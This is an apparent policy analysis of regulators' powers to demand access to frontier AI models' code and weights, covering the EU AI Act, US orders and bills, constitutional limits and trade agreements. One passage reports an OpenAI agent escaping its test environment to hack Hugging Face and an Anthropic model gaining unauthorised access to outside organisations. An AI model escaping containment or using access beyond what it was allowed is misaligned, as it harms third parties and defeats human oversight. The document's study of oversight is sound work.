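The European Commission supervises general-purpose models itself, through its AI Office, and its powers go much further. The European Commission's *Article 92* page sets out the power to evaluate a model, which usually follows a request for information under Article 91. The steps are:

1. The Commission asks the provider for its documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request gives a deadline and warns of fines for incorrect or misleading answers.
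2. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may decide to evaluate the model, after consulting the board of member states' representatives. It can also evaluate a model with systemic risk in order to investigate that risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel, and in that case it need not show that earlier answers fell short.
3. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. This step is optional.
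4. The Commission requests access, giving the legal basis, the purpose, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusing.
5. The provider opens the model to the Commission's staff or to independent experts whom the Commission has appointed.

The European Commission doesn't have to exhaust testing before it asks for code. It can ask for whatever suits the purpose of the evaluation. Under Regulation 2026/1755, that may include code and weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, the ability to inspect and change the system's state while someone is interacting with it, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. Employee access is a useful benchmark because the Commission doesn't have to know in advance what a company's internal tools are called. If engineers can run Heron without its filters, the Commission can ask to do so too.

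The decision may also set minimum speeds. Otherwise, a provider could technically comply while answering so slowly that an evaluator with 50,000 test questions could not finish in a reasonable time. Providers must not impose technical or other limits that materially impede the evaluation.

The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as this is needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A company that could read the test questions would learn what worried the regulator, and might train the model to pass the tests without fixing the underlying fault. But the company would also rely on those logs to notice somebody copying its weights, so it will want some other protection in return.

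Article 92 mentions only application programming interfaces (APIs, through which one program sends requests to another) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Weights and hosting infrastructure appear in the implementing regulation, which the Commission adopted under powers the Act gave it. A provider could resist by arguing that the Commission can't enlarge its own powers this way. The Commission would probably reply that "further appropriate technical means" already covers weights and that the regulation only spells this out. The Commission's argument is stronger, but a legislator elsewhere could avoid the dispute by naming weights in the statute.

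Outside experts must be independent of the provider. When the Commission appoints one, it considers shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with this or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. That could rule out many people, since much of the experience testing frontier models is at firms that the developers pay. The provider may submit reasoned objections to an expert, but the regulation gives it no veto.

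The Commission can fine a provider that refuses access. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a response of no more than 50 pages. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each request for information or access restarts that period, but the total cannot exceed ten years unless a court case suspends the period.

The regulation also lets the Commission order urgent interim measures against a provider before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs evidence that on its face shows an infringement, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It can therefore block a release, at least for a time, as well as inspect the model. Unlike under type approval, the model can go on sale unless the Commission acts.

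### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of these powers concerns two incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent (a model that acts on its own through software tools) escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, which found them insufficient. In October the office sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the first requests went to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

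The Commission now plans formal investigations of both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that these could open in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore finished the first of the steps above and is deciding what to do next.

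The Commission can request access to a model under Article 92 before or after it opens proceedings. Article 92 leads towards an evaluation, whereas proceedings lead towards a fine and would not by themselves give the Commission access to any model. If the replies leave it unable to judge how the companies contained their agents, it could request the model that escaped, with the tools and permissions it had at the time, and test whether it tries to escape again. Records of the test environment would be at least as useful as the weights, because an agent can escape when somebody misconfigures a network, and the weights would not reveal that.

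The companies' best defence is that the Act does not cover research. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market or into service, and the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page also says the Act does not cover development before release. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the law "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape during testing as putting an agent into service. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the interview and the answer of an unnamed Commission official, who agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase but said that it becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The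 Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is a reason to give somebody the power to investigate, but it doesn't show that the Act does so. The exclusion depends on whether the provider has placed the model on the market or put it into service, and a provider whose model breaks out has done neither in any ordinary sense. Article 2(8) has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these agents to hack other companies.

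A better argument for the Commission is that a company that uses a model in its own business has put it into service, even if it never sells it. Apollo Research, which evaluates frontier models, argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally. This argument would help the Commission if the companies were using the agents for ordinary work as well as testing them. Another argument is that providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, and Recital 114 describes measures along a model's whole lifecycle. Once a company puts a model on the market, the Commission could therefore ask the company what it learned from an escape during testing and what it changed. The people who spoke to Bloomberg similarly suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

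Timing may matter too. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, and the Commission's power to fine these providers began on 2 August. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the Commission can't fine it for anything that ended before then, though that argument wouldn't cover a failure that continued into August.

A legislator can avoid this dispute by making training or internal use, instead of sale, trigger the duty to give access. The regulator would then have a right to examine a model as soon as it crosses the threshold, which is also when the model may first be able to escape.

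### Voluntary access in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners". The developers help the government choose those partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises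 a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

The 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, which may happen well before public release. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, an article on the website Just Security, points out that the order doesn't define a trusted partner or limit how long a model may be restricted to such partners. The order also doesn't specify what access includes, so it could mean the weights or only an account through which officials can send questions.

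The length of the access period was a compromise. *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that an earlier draft had 90 days, and that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, after technology leaders objected. Some of them feared that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing requirement.

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to both. Export controls normally restrict what a company sends abroad, but under US law, sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country can also count as an export. A company that offers a model publicly online can't easily tell which users are foreign, which may be why Americans lost access too.

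On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. The company said it had planned a wider launch but limited it at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad release. The voluntary framework followed in early August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed the framework was final but gave no details. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

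### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner made the fullest case that the government already licenses AI models in practice in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the government now sets the standards powerful models must meet, decides who gets them early and approves their public release dates. No single step is a licence, but every developer saw what happened to Anthropic in June, and OpenAI accepted a restricted launch two weeks later. The Center is a progressive think tank that often criticises the administration, but its politics don't change the sequence of events.

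Tillipman adds that government purchasing could make the system compulsory without any threat. The large developers all sell to the federal government or want to. An agency buying an AI service could score bidders higher if their models have been through the review, and later make the review a condition of bidding. Government rules for cloud computing developed in much this way, from guidance to a practical requirement and then to a statute. Contractors would also pass the condition on to their suppliers, so a developer could come under it without signing a government contract.

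There is also a serious case that this is not licensing. The order disclaims any power to license, and a president could not create that power alone. Just Security argues that without a statute the courts would quickly block a mandatory permit. No published rule penalises a developer for staying out of the framework, and some companies welcomed it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the order "gets the balance right". The export controls came from a separate trade power that long predates the order and applies whether or not a developer joins the review. Conner himself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

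The evidence is thin, consisting of one company that the government stopped and one that agreed to wait. Outsiders don't know what would have happened if OpenAI had refused. But the government showed in June that it can take a model away from the public, and to a developer choosing a launch date, that matters more than whether the arrangement is called voluntary. Developers therefore face some of the constraints of a licence with little of the protection. A licensing law would normally set out what an applicant has to prove, how long officials have to decide and where to appeal. Here the threshold is classified, the framework is unpublished, and the order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

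### Senator Warner's bill

The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S.5061), which U.S. Senator Mark Warner proposed in July 2026, would make early access a legal duty. At least 21 days before putting a frontier model on the market, a provider would have to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center access to it, including the weights and the configuration files, runtimes or software libraries needed to operate it. This is roughly what an agency needs to run the model on its own machines. The list leaves out the training code and training data, so the NSA could study how a model behaves but might struggle to find out why.

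The bill defines a frontier model as any model, or system combining several models, that performs, or could be modified to perform, at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Including combinations addresses Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of two harmless models that become dangerous together. A new board within NIST would work out how to measure these capabilities. But the government would have 90 days to create the board, and the bill doesn't delay the duty to give access. For at least the first few months, developers would have to judge for themselves whether their models were covered.

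The NSA would have no power to refuse a release. It would share "relevant guidance", but the provider could ignore it and launch on the twenty-second day, even if the NSA had not finished testing. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) calls this in effect a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime. The firm also notes that the bill has no procedure for settling disagreements over test results and does not explain how companies would take part in a classified review.

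A provider that breaks the access rule faces a penalty of at least $100,000 a day, with no upper limit. The bill counts the days on which the model is available without the NSA's guidance, which produces some odd results. Suppose Heron's developer gives the NSA access on 1 March and launches on 11 March, eleven days too early. If the NSA issues its guidance on 31 March, the model has been available for 20 days without it and the developer owes at least $2 million. If the guidance arrives on 10 March, the developer has still broken the 21-day rule, but no days count towards the fine. If the NSA never issues guidance, the fine keeps growing for as long as Heron is available, even though the NSA has had the weights since 1 March.

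In practice many violators would pay nothing, because the Attorney General must first give the provider seven days to comply by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. This grace period is fair to a company that misjudged whether its model was covered. But a company acting in bad faith could launch early, gain customers and publicity, and withdraw the model only after receiving notice. If the model were open-weight, withdrawing it would not recall copies that people had already downloaded.

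The bill also creates a register at NIST. Providers would have to enter each frontier model before putting it on the market, and could contest whether they need to register it. They could also use the register to attest that they had submitted the model to the NSA for testing. The bill provides no fine for failing to register, because the penalty clause applies only to "subsection (c)", the duty to give access, and the duty to register is in subsection (d). NIST's duty to report violations to the Attorney General has the same limit. But the Attorney General "shall enforce this section", which includes the register, and so might ask a court to order a company to file.

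This looks like an oversight, and adding "or (d)" to the penalty clause would not fully fix it. The fine would still depend on whether the provider had received the NSA's guidance, which is unrelated to whether it had registered. Failure to register should carry its own daily penalty until the provider files.

The bill also leaves unclear who could read the register. It calls for "a registry of frontier models that are available to the public". King & Spalding describe this as a public registry, but grammatically "available to the public" describes the models. If that reading is right, the bill would not require NIST to publish any entries.

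### Two other bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a stricter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over the underlying code, training data, weights and details of how they trained the system. They could not deploy a system without meeting these duties, and the penalty would be at least $1 million a day. But if a developer cooperated, the department could not refuse its system for doing badly in the tests. The department would instead propose to Congress a permanent system of oversight, which might include licensing.

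The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would leave most inspection to private firms. The Commerce Department would license "independent verification organizations". The largest developers, those with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over the previous three years, would each have to hire one. The verifier could demand access to unredacted materials, records, staff, systems and anything else it reasonably needs. The bill does not list weights or source code here, but they would surely qualify if an assessment depended on them. Developers could impose narrow security rules, and the verifier would have to report any limit that materially restricted its work. The verifier would submit a report at least every six months, covering models in internal use as well as those on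 sale. Officials could see the full report and the material behind it, and could order an extra assessment after an incident.

The bill's register would list companies but not their models. A large developer that developed, deployed or operated a frontier model without filing its names, offices, main owners and contact details would face a fine of $10,000 a day.

Unlike the other two bills, the FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a model. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a risk is, roughly, a threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A first order would last at most 45 days, and could end sooner once the Secretary had ruled on a developer's request for a hearing. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed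 on new findings. Developers could get a hearing and then go to court. Anyone who deliberately broke an order could face up to ten years in prison.

| | S.5061 (Warner) | Hawley–Blumenthal | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | NSA | Department of Energy | Private verifiers with a federal licence |
| Access to what | Weights and the software needed to run them | Code, training data, weights and training details, on request | Whatever the assessment reasonably needs |
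| Fine for refusing access | At least $100,000 a day | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day |
| Register | Of models, with no fine | None | Of companies, with a fine of $10,000 a day |
| Can officials stop a model they think unsafe? | No | No | Yes, by temporary order |

The emergency power would also be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This clause might not prevent a repeat of June's export controls, because it covers only restrictions imposed for that reason. The Commerce Department could argue that the clause did not apply because it was keeping a technology away from foreign rivals.

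The bill would keep states from filling the gap themselves, because it would bar them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas, including outside access to weights or source code for audits of catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether "new" would exempt laws that states have already passed. State legislators drafting an access power now have to consider that Congress might override it.

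None of the three bills has become law. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. In late July, King & Spalding judged that Warner's bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended, and the FRONTIER Act was then only a week old. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Senate negotiators have a separate draft on blocking unsafe models, so a power to demand weights could return in 2027 as part of a broader law. That law would also have to survive constitutional objections to compelled disclosure.

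## Legal limits on compelled disclosure

In the United States, a provider that receives a demand for code or weights can argue that the demand takes its property, is an unreasonable search or forces it to speak. In many countries, it may also be able to rely on a trade agreement that protects source code. Most of these arguments are much stronger against a duty to publish the material than against a duty to show it to officials in confidence.

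### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that gives a business an advantage because its competitors don't have it. Heron's weights would qualify for as long as the developer guarded them, and its training code probably would too. The developer's lawyer would argue that a law demanding the weights violates the Fifth Amendment, which bars the US government from taking private property without just compensation.

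In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets are property but rejected most of Monsanto's claim that the government had taken them. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health and safety data, which it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. The law let the EPA publish much of this data and use it to judge rivals' applications. Whether that was a taking depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data:

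- Before October 1972 the pesticide law did not say what the EPA could do with safety data. Monsanto had no promise of secrecy to rely on, so there was no taking.
- From then until September 1978, the law promised to protect whatever the company and the EPA agreed was a trade secret. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- After September 1978 the law spelled out what the EPA could use and disclose. Monsanto submitted data on those terms in exchange for the right to sell pesticides, so there was no taking.

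Legislators should state in the statute who may see a model's weights and what they may do with them. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, the Court looked at when Monsanto submitted its data, not when it paid for the research, so a law passed in 2027 could probably cover a model trained in 2026 if the developer submitted it after the law took effect. Agencies that test models under voluntary agreements should be careful about promising secrecy, because a written guarantee could turn a later publication into a taking. The government might then owe the developer the market value of what the developer lost.

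A developer challenging a disclosure requirement could cite two later cases. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. The state had argued that the companies accepted this condition by selling there. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to extend *Monsanto* to raisin growers. It said that selling raisins was not a special benefit granted by the government, and described *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous substances. A court would have to decide whether a frontier model is more like the pesticides in *Monsanto* or the raisins in *Horne*. Pesticides are the closer comparison if the model can help someone make a biological weapon.

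The regulator has a very strong defense against a takings claim if officials only examine the weights in confidence. In *Monsanto*, the secret's value was the advantage it gave over competitors, and a developer keeps that advantage as long as no competitor sees the weights. The defense is weaker if the regulator publishes them, but the developer must still identify the secret. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, raised a takings claim against a California law on training data. The judge accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle but found that xAI had not identified its own precisely enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. A developer defending its weights would not have this problem, because it could point to a single file.

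European law deals with trade secrets mainly through a duty of confidentiality. Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, "including source code". Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The duty of confidentiality also covers anything a market surveillance authority obtains (Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou, 2025, *Market surveillance and control of AI systems in the Union market*). A provider therefore can't refuse a request merely because it covers a trade secret, but it can argue that the data isn't strictly necessary.

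A provider facing a fine could also learn a competitor's secrets, because it has a right to see the evidence in the European Commission's file, which might include the competitor's documents. Under the Commission's regulation of July 2026, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the unredacted versions. Any of them who takes a job with the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation must tell the Commission. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from them.

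### Searches

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects business premises and records as well as homes. A lawyer could argue that if an official can demand a model's weights at any time, and the company is fined for refusing, the demand is a search without a warrant.

The best precedent for this argument is the U.S. Supreme Court's *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record guests' details and show the records to any police officer on demand. Police could immediately arrest an owner who refused, and the penalty was up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. The Court struck down the inspection rule 5–4 because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced a penalty.

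A regulator can meet this requirement easily. Under *Patel*, officials can issue an administrative subpoena, typically a simple form, without any evidence of a violation. A hearing is necessary only if the owner objects, and an administrative law judge can hold it. Federal bodies had about 335 powers to issue such subpoenas in 2002. The constitutional objection could therefore defeat an access power that lacks a review clause, but adding one would resolve it. Senator Warner's bill, which sets a fine of at least $100,000 a day, would be safer from challenge if providers could take their objections to a judge before the fines began.

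"Closely regulated" industries get less protection. Officials can inspect them without a warrant or prior review if the government has a substantial interest, such inspections are necessary, and the statute limits inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant. In *Patel* the Court counted only four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. Lower courts have applied the exception to more industries, a practice the Institute for Justice's *Warrantless Inspections of Businesses* criticizes. According to Casemine's *Thompson v. Wilson*, a federal appeals court applied it in November 2025 to Maine's lobster boats, which must carry GPS trackers that run whenever the boats are in the water.

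A legislator would be unwise to depend on the exception for frontier AI, because it rests partly on a history of government oversight, and frontier AI has very little. A regulator might still argue that frontier AI belongs on the list because it is dangerous, whereas the Court said that hotels "are not intrinsically dangerous".

Advance review gives a dishonest provider time to alter or delete a model. The Court considered the same worry about hotel registers and said that police could guard a register until the hearing. An AI statute could require the provider to preserve the model and submit its hash within a day, while letting the provider contest everything else. If the provider lost, the inspector could use the hash to check that the provider had handed over the same file it had at the time of the request.

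### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and companies can invoke it too. xAI is invoking it to challenge California's Assembly Bill 2013, which since January 2026 has required developers to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary covers 12 topics, including where the data came from, roughly how much there is, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information.

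The outcome may depend on which legal test the courts use. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The government needs a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law, and it usually loses.
- **The *Central Hudson* test** applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary.
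- **The *Zauderer* test** applies to commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. They need only be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome, so most survive.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the California law while xAI's case proceeds. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models, according to his order, which is quoted at length in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). He applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising. xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but he thought it had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" once there was more evidence about how useful the summaries are.

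xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November. It had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. xAI wants strict scrutiny and argues that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech", as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, and the trial court has paused its own proceedings. Developers must still publish the summaries in the meantime.

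The Ninth Circuit's other recent decisions suggest that it is more willing to let states compel companies to disclose facts than opinions. It has blocked California laws that required social media companies to report on how they handle hate speech and misinformation, and online services to assess risks to children. In November 2026 it let the state require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. But it temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

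A requirement to register a model's size, training compute and hash is therefore fairly safe legally. A duty to assess and describe the model's dangers is riskier, and keeping the assessment confidential may not be enough to make the duty lawful. The court objected to making businesses write the blocked reports on risks to children, even though the reports were to go to the state's attorney general, who had to keep them confidential.

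A demand for weights is easier to defend, because the provider hands over an existing file and doesn't have to express a view. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. If so, the speech objection is even weaker for weights than for source code.

### Source-code clauses in trade agreements

A foreign provider may also be able to object under a trade agreement. Several agreements bar a government from requiring "the transfer of, or access to" source code owned by a company from another member country. CSIS's *Reinforce, Don't Reopen* describes the North American version as a bar on demanding proprietary code as a condition of doing business. The agreements differ in how much they still allow regulators to require.

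| Agreement | What it forbids | What a regulator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| US–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), Article 19.16 | Requiring source code, or "an algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | Demand either for "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", with safeguards against leaks |
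| Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), Article 14.17 | Requiring source code as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | Demand code for software that isn't "mass-market" or that runs critical infrastructure; require changes to code so that it complies with the law |
| EU–Japan agreement, Article 8.73 | Requiring source code, whether or not as a condition of sale | Demand code to remedy a breach of competition law or enforce intellectual property rights |
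| EU–UK agreement, Article 207 | Requiring source code, whether or not as a condition of sale | Demand code under competition law, through a court, or under laws protecting the safety of users online |

All four also have general exceptions for aims such as public safety and national security. These usually require the government to show that its measure is necessary, although the USMCA and CPTPP let each government judge its own essential security interests. The AI Act's rule on high-risk systems has a good chance of passing a necessity test, because authorities may ask for source code only after other checks have failed.

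The North American exception suits an official who wants one company's code after an incident much better than it suits a standing rule. If Canada required every American developer to deposit its training code before selling a model there, it would be making access a condition of sale without any specific investigation, so it would need one of the general exceptions. Canada could avoid this problem for software its own government buys, because the USMCA's digital rules exempt procurement, as ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) points out.

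None of these clauses mentions weights. The USMCA defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps, taken to solve a problem or obtain a result", and protects one only if it is expressed in the source code. A model's weights are in a separate file, as in the loan example, so on the treaty's ordinary meaning a regulator may demand them. A provider could reply that the weights are the most valuable part of its software, so a clause meant to protect software secrets should cover them. This argument is a reasonable one for amending the treaty, but the current text gives it little support.

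The text of the USMCA may change. The United States declined to renew the agreement in its current form on 1 July 2026, which led to annual reviews that could run until 2036, according to ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker*. Technology companies want to extend the digital rules in ways that would restrict AI regulation, according to Public Citizen's *Big Tech Pushes for More Giveaways in USMCA Negotiations* (2025). In a letter to the US trade representative, the Office of Rep. Schakowsky warns against secrecy rules that would stop governments from asking how model weights operate. The talks matter to legislators who want access to weights, because adding two words to Article 19.16 could extend its limits on disclosure to weights.

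Even a clear breach of these clauses would not by itself let a provider refuse disclosure. Companies generally can't enforce the clauses themselves, so the provider would have to persuade its own government to bring a dispute. None of the four agreements binds the EU towards the United States, so OpenAI and Anthropic, as American companies, can't use them to resist the Commission.

### Regulation AT and India's smartphone standards

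The most instructive American dispute over source code began in November 2015, when the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, proposed rules called Regulation AT. Algorithmic trading firms would have had to keep their source code in a repository and open it to the CFTC and the Justice Department on request, like other business records. The CFTC could already subpoena code when investigating a firm, but under the proposal it would not have needed a subpoena.

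Trading firms objected that their code was their most valuable property and that hackers might steal it from the government. A year later the CFTC offered a compromise under which its staff could get code only through a subpoena or a "special call", and the commissioners would have to approve each one. Commissioner Christopher Giancarlo still dissented because the special call, unlike a subpoena, gave firms no chance to challenge it in court before complying. He became the agency's chairman in 2017. In 2020 the CFTC withdrew the unfinished rules and instead adopted general principles on trading risk, which included no special right to source code.

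The CFTC could still subpoena code, so it lost only a convenience. It might have kept more of its proposal if it had included prior review from the start, as the Supreme Court had required in *Patel* five months earlier. But the agency also never persuaded the industry that it needed routine access to code rather than records of the programs' market activity.

India's case is less clear. On 11 January 2026, Reuters reported that the government was considering making 83 security standards for smartphones legally binding. The story, carried by Dawn as *India proposes requiring smartphone makers to share source code with govt* (2026), said that Apple and Samsung were among the companies privately opposing the plan. Manufacturers would have to carry out a full security assessment, which Indian laboratories could check by reviewing the source code, and alert the government to major software updates.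 According to the version in Tabla, the industry group MAIT replied in a confidential document that code review was "not possible" because of secrecy and privacy. The same report said that Apple had refused China's requests for source code between 2014 and 2016.

The government's press office called the report fake the same day. It said that India had not proposed any measure to force manufacturers to share source code and that any future rules would follow consultation, according to The Wire's *Union Govt Refutes Report That It Asked Smartphone Makers to Disclose Devices*. The two accounts may be less contradictory than they seem, because officials can discuss a draft with companies, as Reuters described, without formally proposing it. The companies' lobbying was not certain to succeed, since India had imposed rigorous testing on security cameras the year before despite similar complaints,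 as Financial Express' *Govt seeks source code* (2026) notes.

### Foreign providers and published weights

Suppose Heron's developer is in a country that won't help the regulator, and has no office, staff or bank account in the regulator's jurisdiction. The AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and it generally requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. The regulator can send that representative a request, but the weights and the engineers are abroad. If the provider ignores a fine, a court in its home country may refuse to enforce it.

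A regulator's main power is over access to its market. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese company DeepSeek what it did with users' data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, although people could still reach the service in other ways. This pressure works best on a company that wants customers in the country, and it can punish a refusal to disclose information but doesn't produce the information.

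A provider willing to disclose may also face a conflict of laws. China's Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If the United States again imposed export controls on a model, as it did on Anthropic's in June 2026, the provider might need an American licence before letting officials in Brussels examine the weights. Because a provider can't obey two conflicting laws, regulators would have to settle such conflicts with each other.

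When a model's weights are public, the regulator can copy the file, compute its hash and test the model without asking permission. The developer can no longer object that the weights are a trade secret, because under *Monsanto* the property right ends when the owner discloses the secret to people who have no duty to keep it. The training data and code may still contain trade secrets, and the regulator would need the usual legal powers to get those. California's training-data law also covers open-weight models, as it has no general exemption for them.

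To remove such a model from circulation, a regulator can act against hosting companies and businesses within its jurisdiction that offer the model to others. In the United States, an order against publishing the weights would face a separate First Amendment challenge. Mark and Scher consider restrictions on open release a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it happens. Neither kind of order would remove the copies already on people's own computers.

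## Inspecting code and weights and holding them in escrow

Once a regulator has the right to examine a model, it and the provider have to agree on where the model will be during the examination. The provider can send the regulator a copy, open a room at its own premises, let inspectors connect to its machines over a network, or place the model in a secure environment run by a third party. The choice affects who could steal the weights and who can watch the inspectors. Theft is a bigger worry than with most software, because anyone who copies the weights has most of what the developer spent hundreds of millions of dollars to make. Providers also keep replacing their models, so a regulator may need a copy held in escrow to return to an old version after an inspection ends.

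### Where the inspection takes place

| Arrangement | What the inspector can do | Who could steal or alter the model | Who can watch the inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy sent to the regulator | Run any test and retrain the model | The regulator's staff or its hackers could steal it; the provider could send a different version | Only the regulator |
| Room at the provider's premises | Read code and records; run tests on the provider's machines | Theft is difficult; the provider could load a different version | The provider |
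| Remote access | Whatever the provider's interface allows | Someone with a stolen login could misuse it; the provider could substitute another version | The provider, through its logs |
| Third party's secure environment | Any analysis the host allows | The host's staff or its hackers could steal it; the provider could deliver a different version | The host |

A copy gives inspectors the most freedom. They can train Heron further to see whether its safeguards can be removed, without the developer learning what they tried. But the regulator needs its own chips and engineers, and thieves can then steal the weights from the regulator as well as the developer. Hackers have breached government systems before. Chinese hackers took "reams" of personal data from the US government's personnel office, as the D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, noted in a ruling on TikTok. The developer also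 has to trust that the regulator has deleted the copy afterwards. This arrangement suits few agencies other than those that already run classified networks, such as the NSA.

American courts have long experience with restricted access to source code. The federal court for Northern California has a model order for patent cases under which a company puts its source code on a computer with no network connection, in a secured room. The other side's experts can read the code there and ask for printouts of limited portions, but they can't otherwise copy it. This works less well for a frontier model, because inspectors need to run the model on machines the provider has set up. The provider can see what they ask for and usually what they type. It could also load a better-behaved version for the visit, so inspectors should use their own software to check the loaded model's hash against the register.

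An inspection room is most useful for material that should never leave the site. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some information to only part of an audit team, on site and under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement. For information too sensitive to share directly, they suggest that an AI system could summarise or analyse it. The inspectors should then choose the system and write its instructions, because both affect how reliable the summary is.

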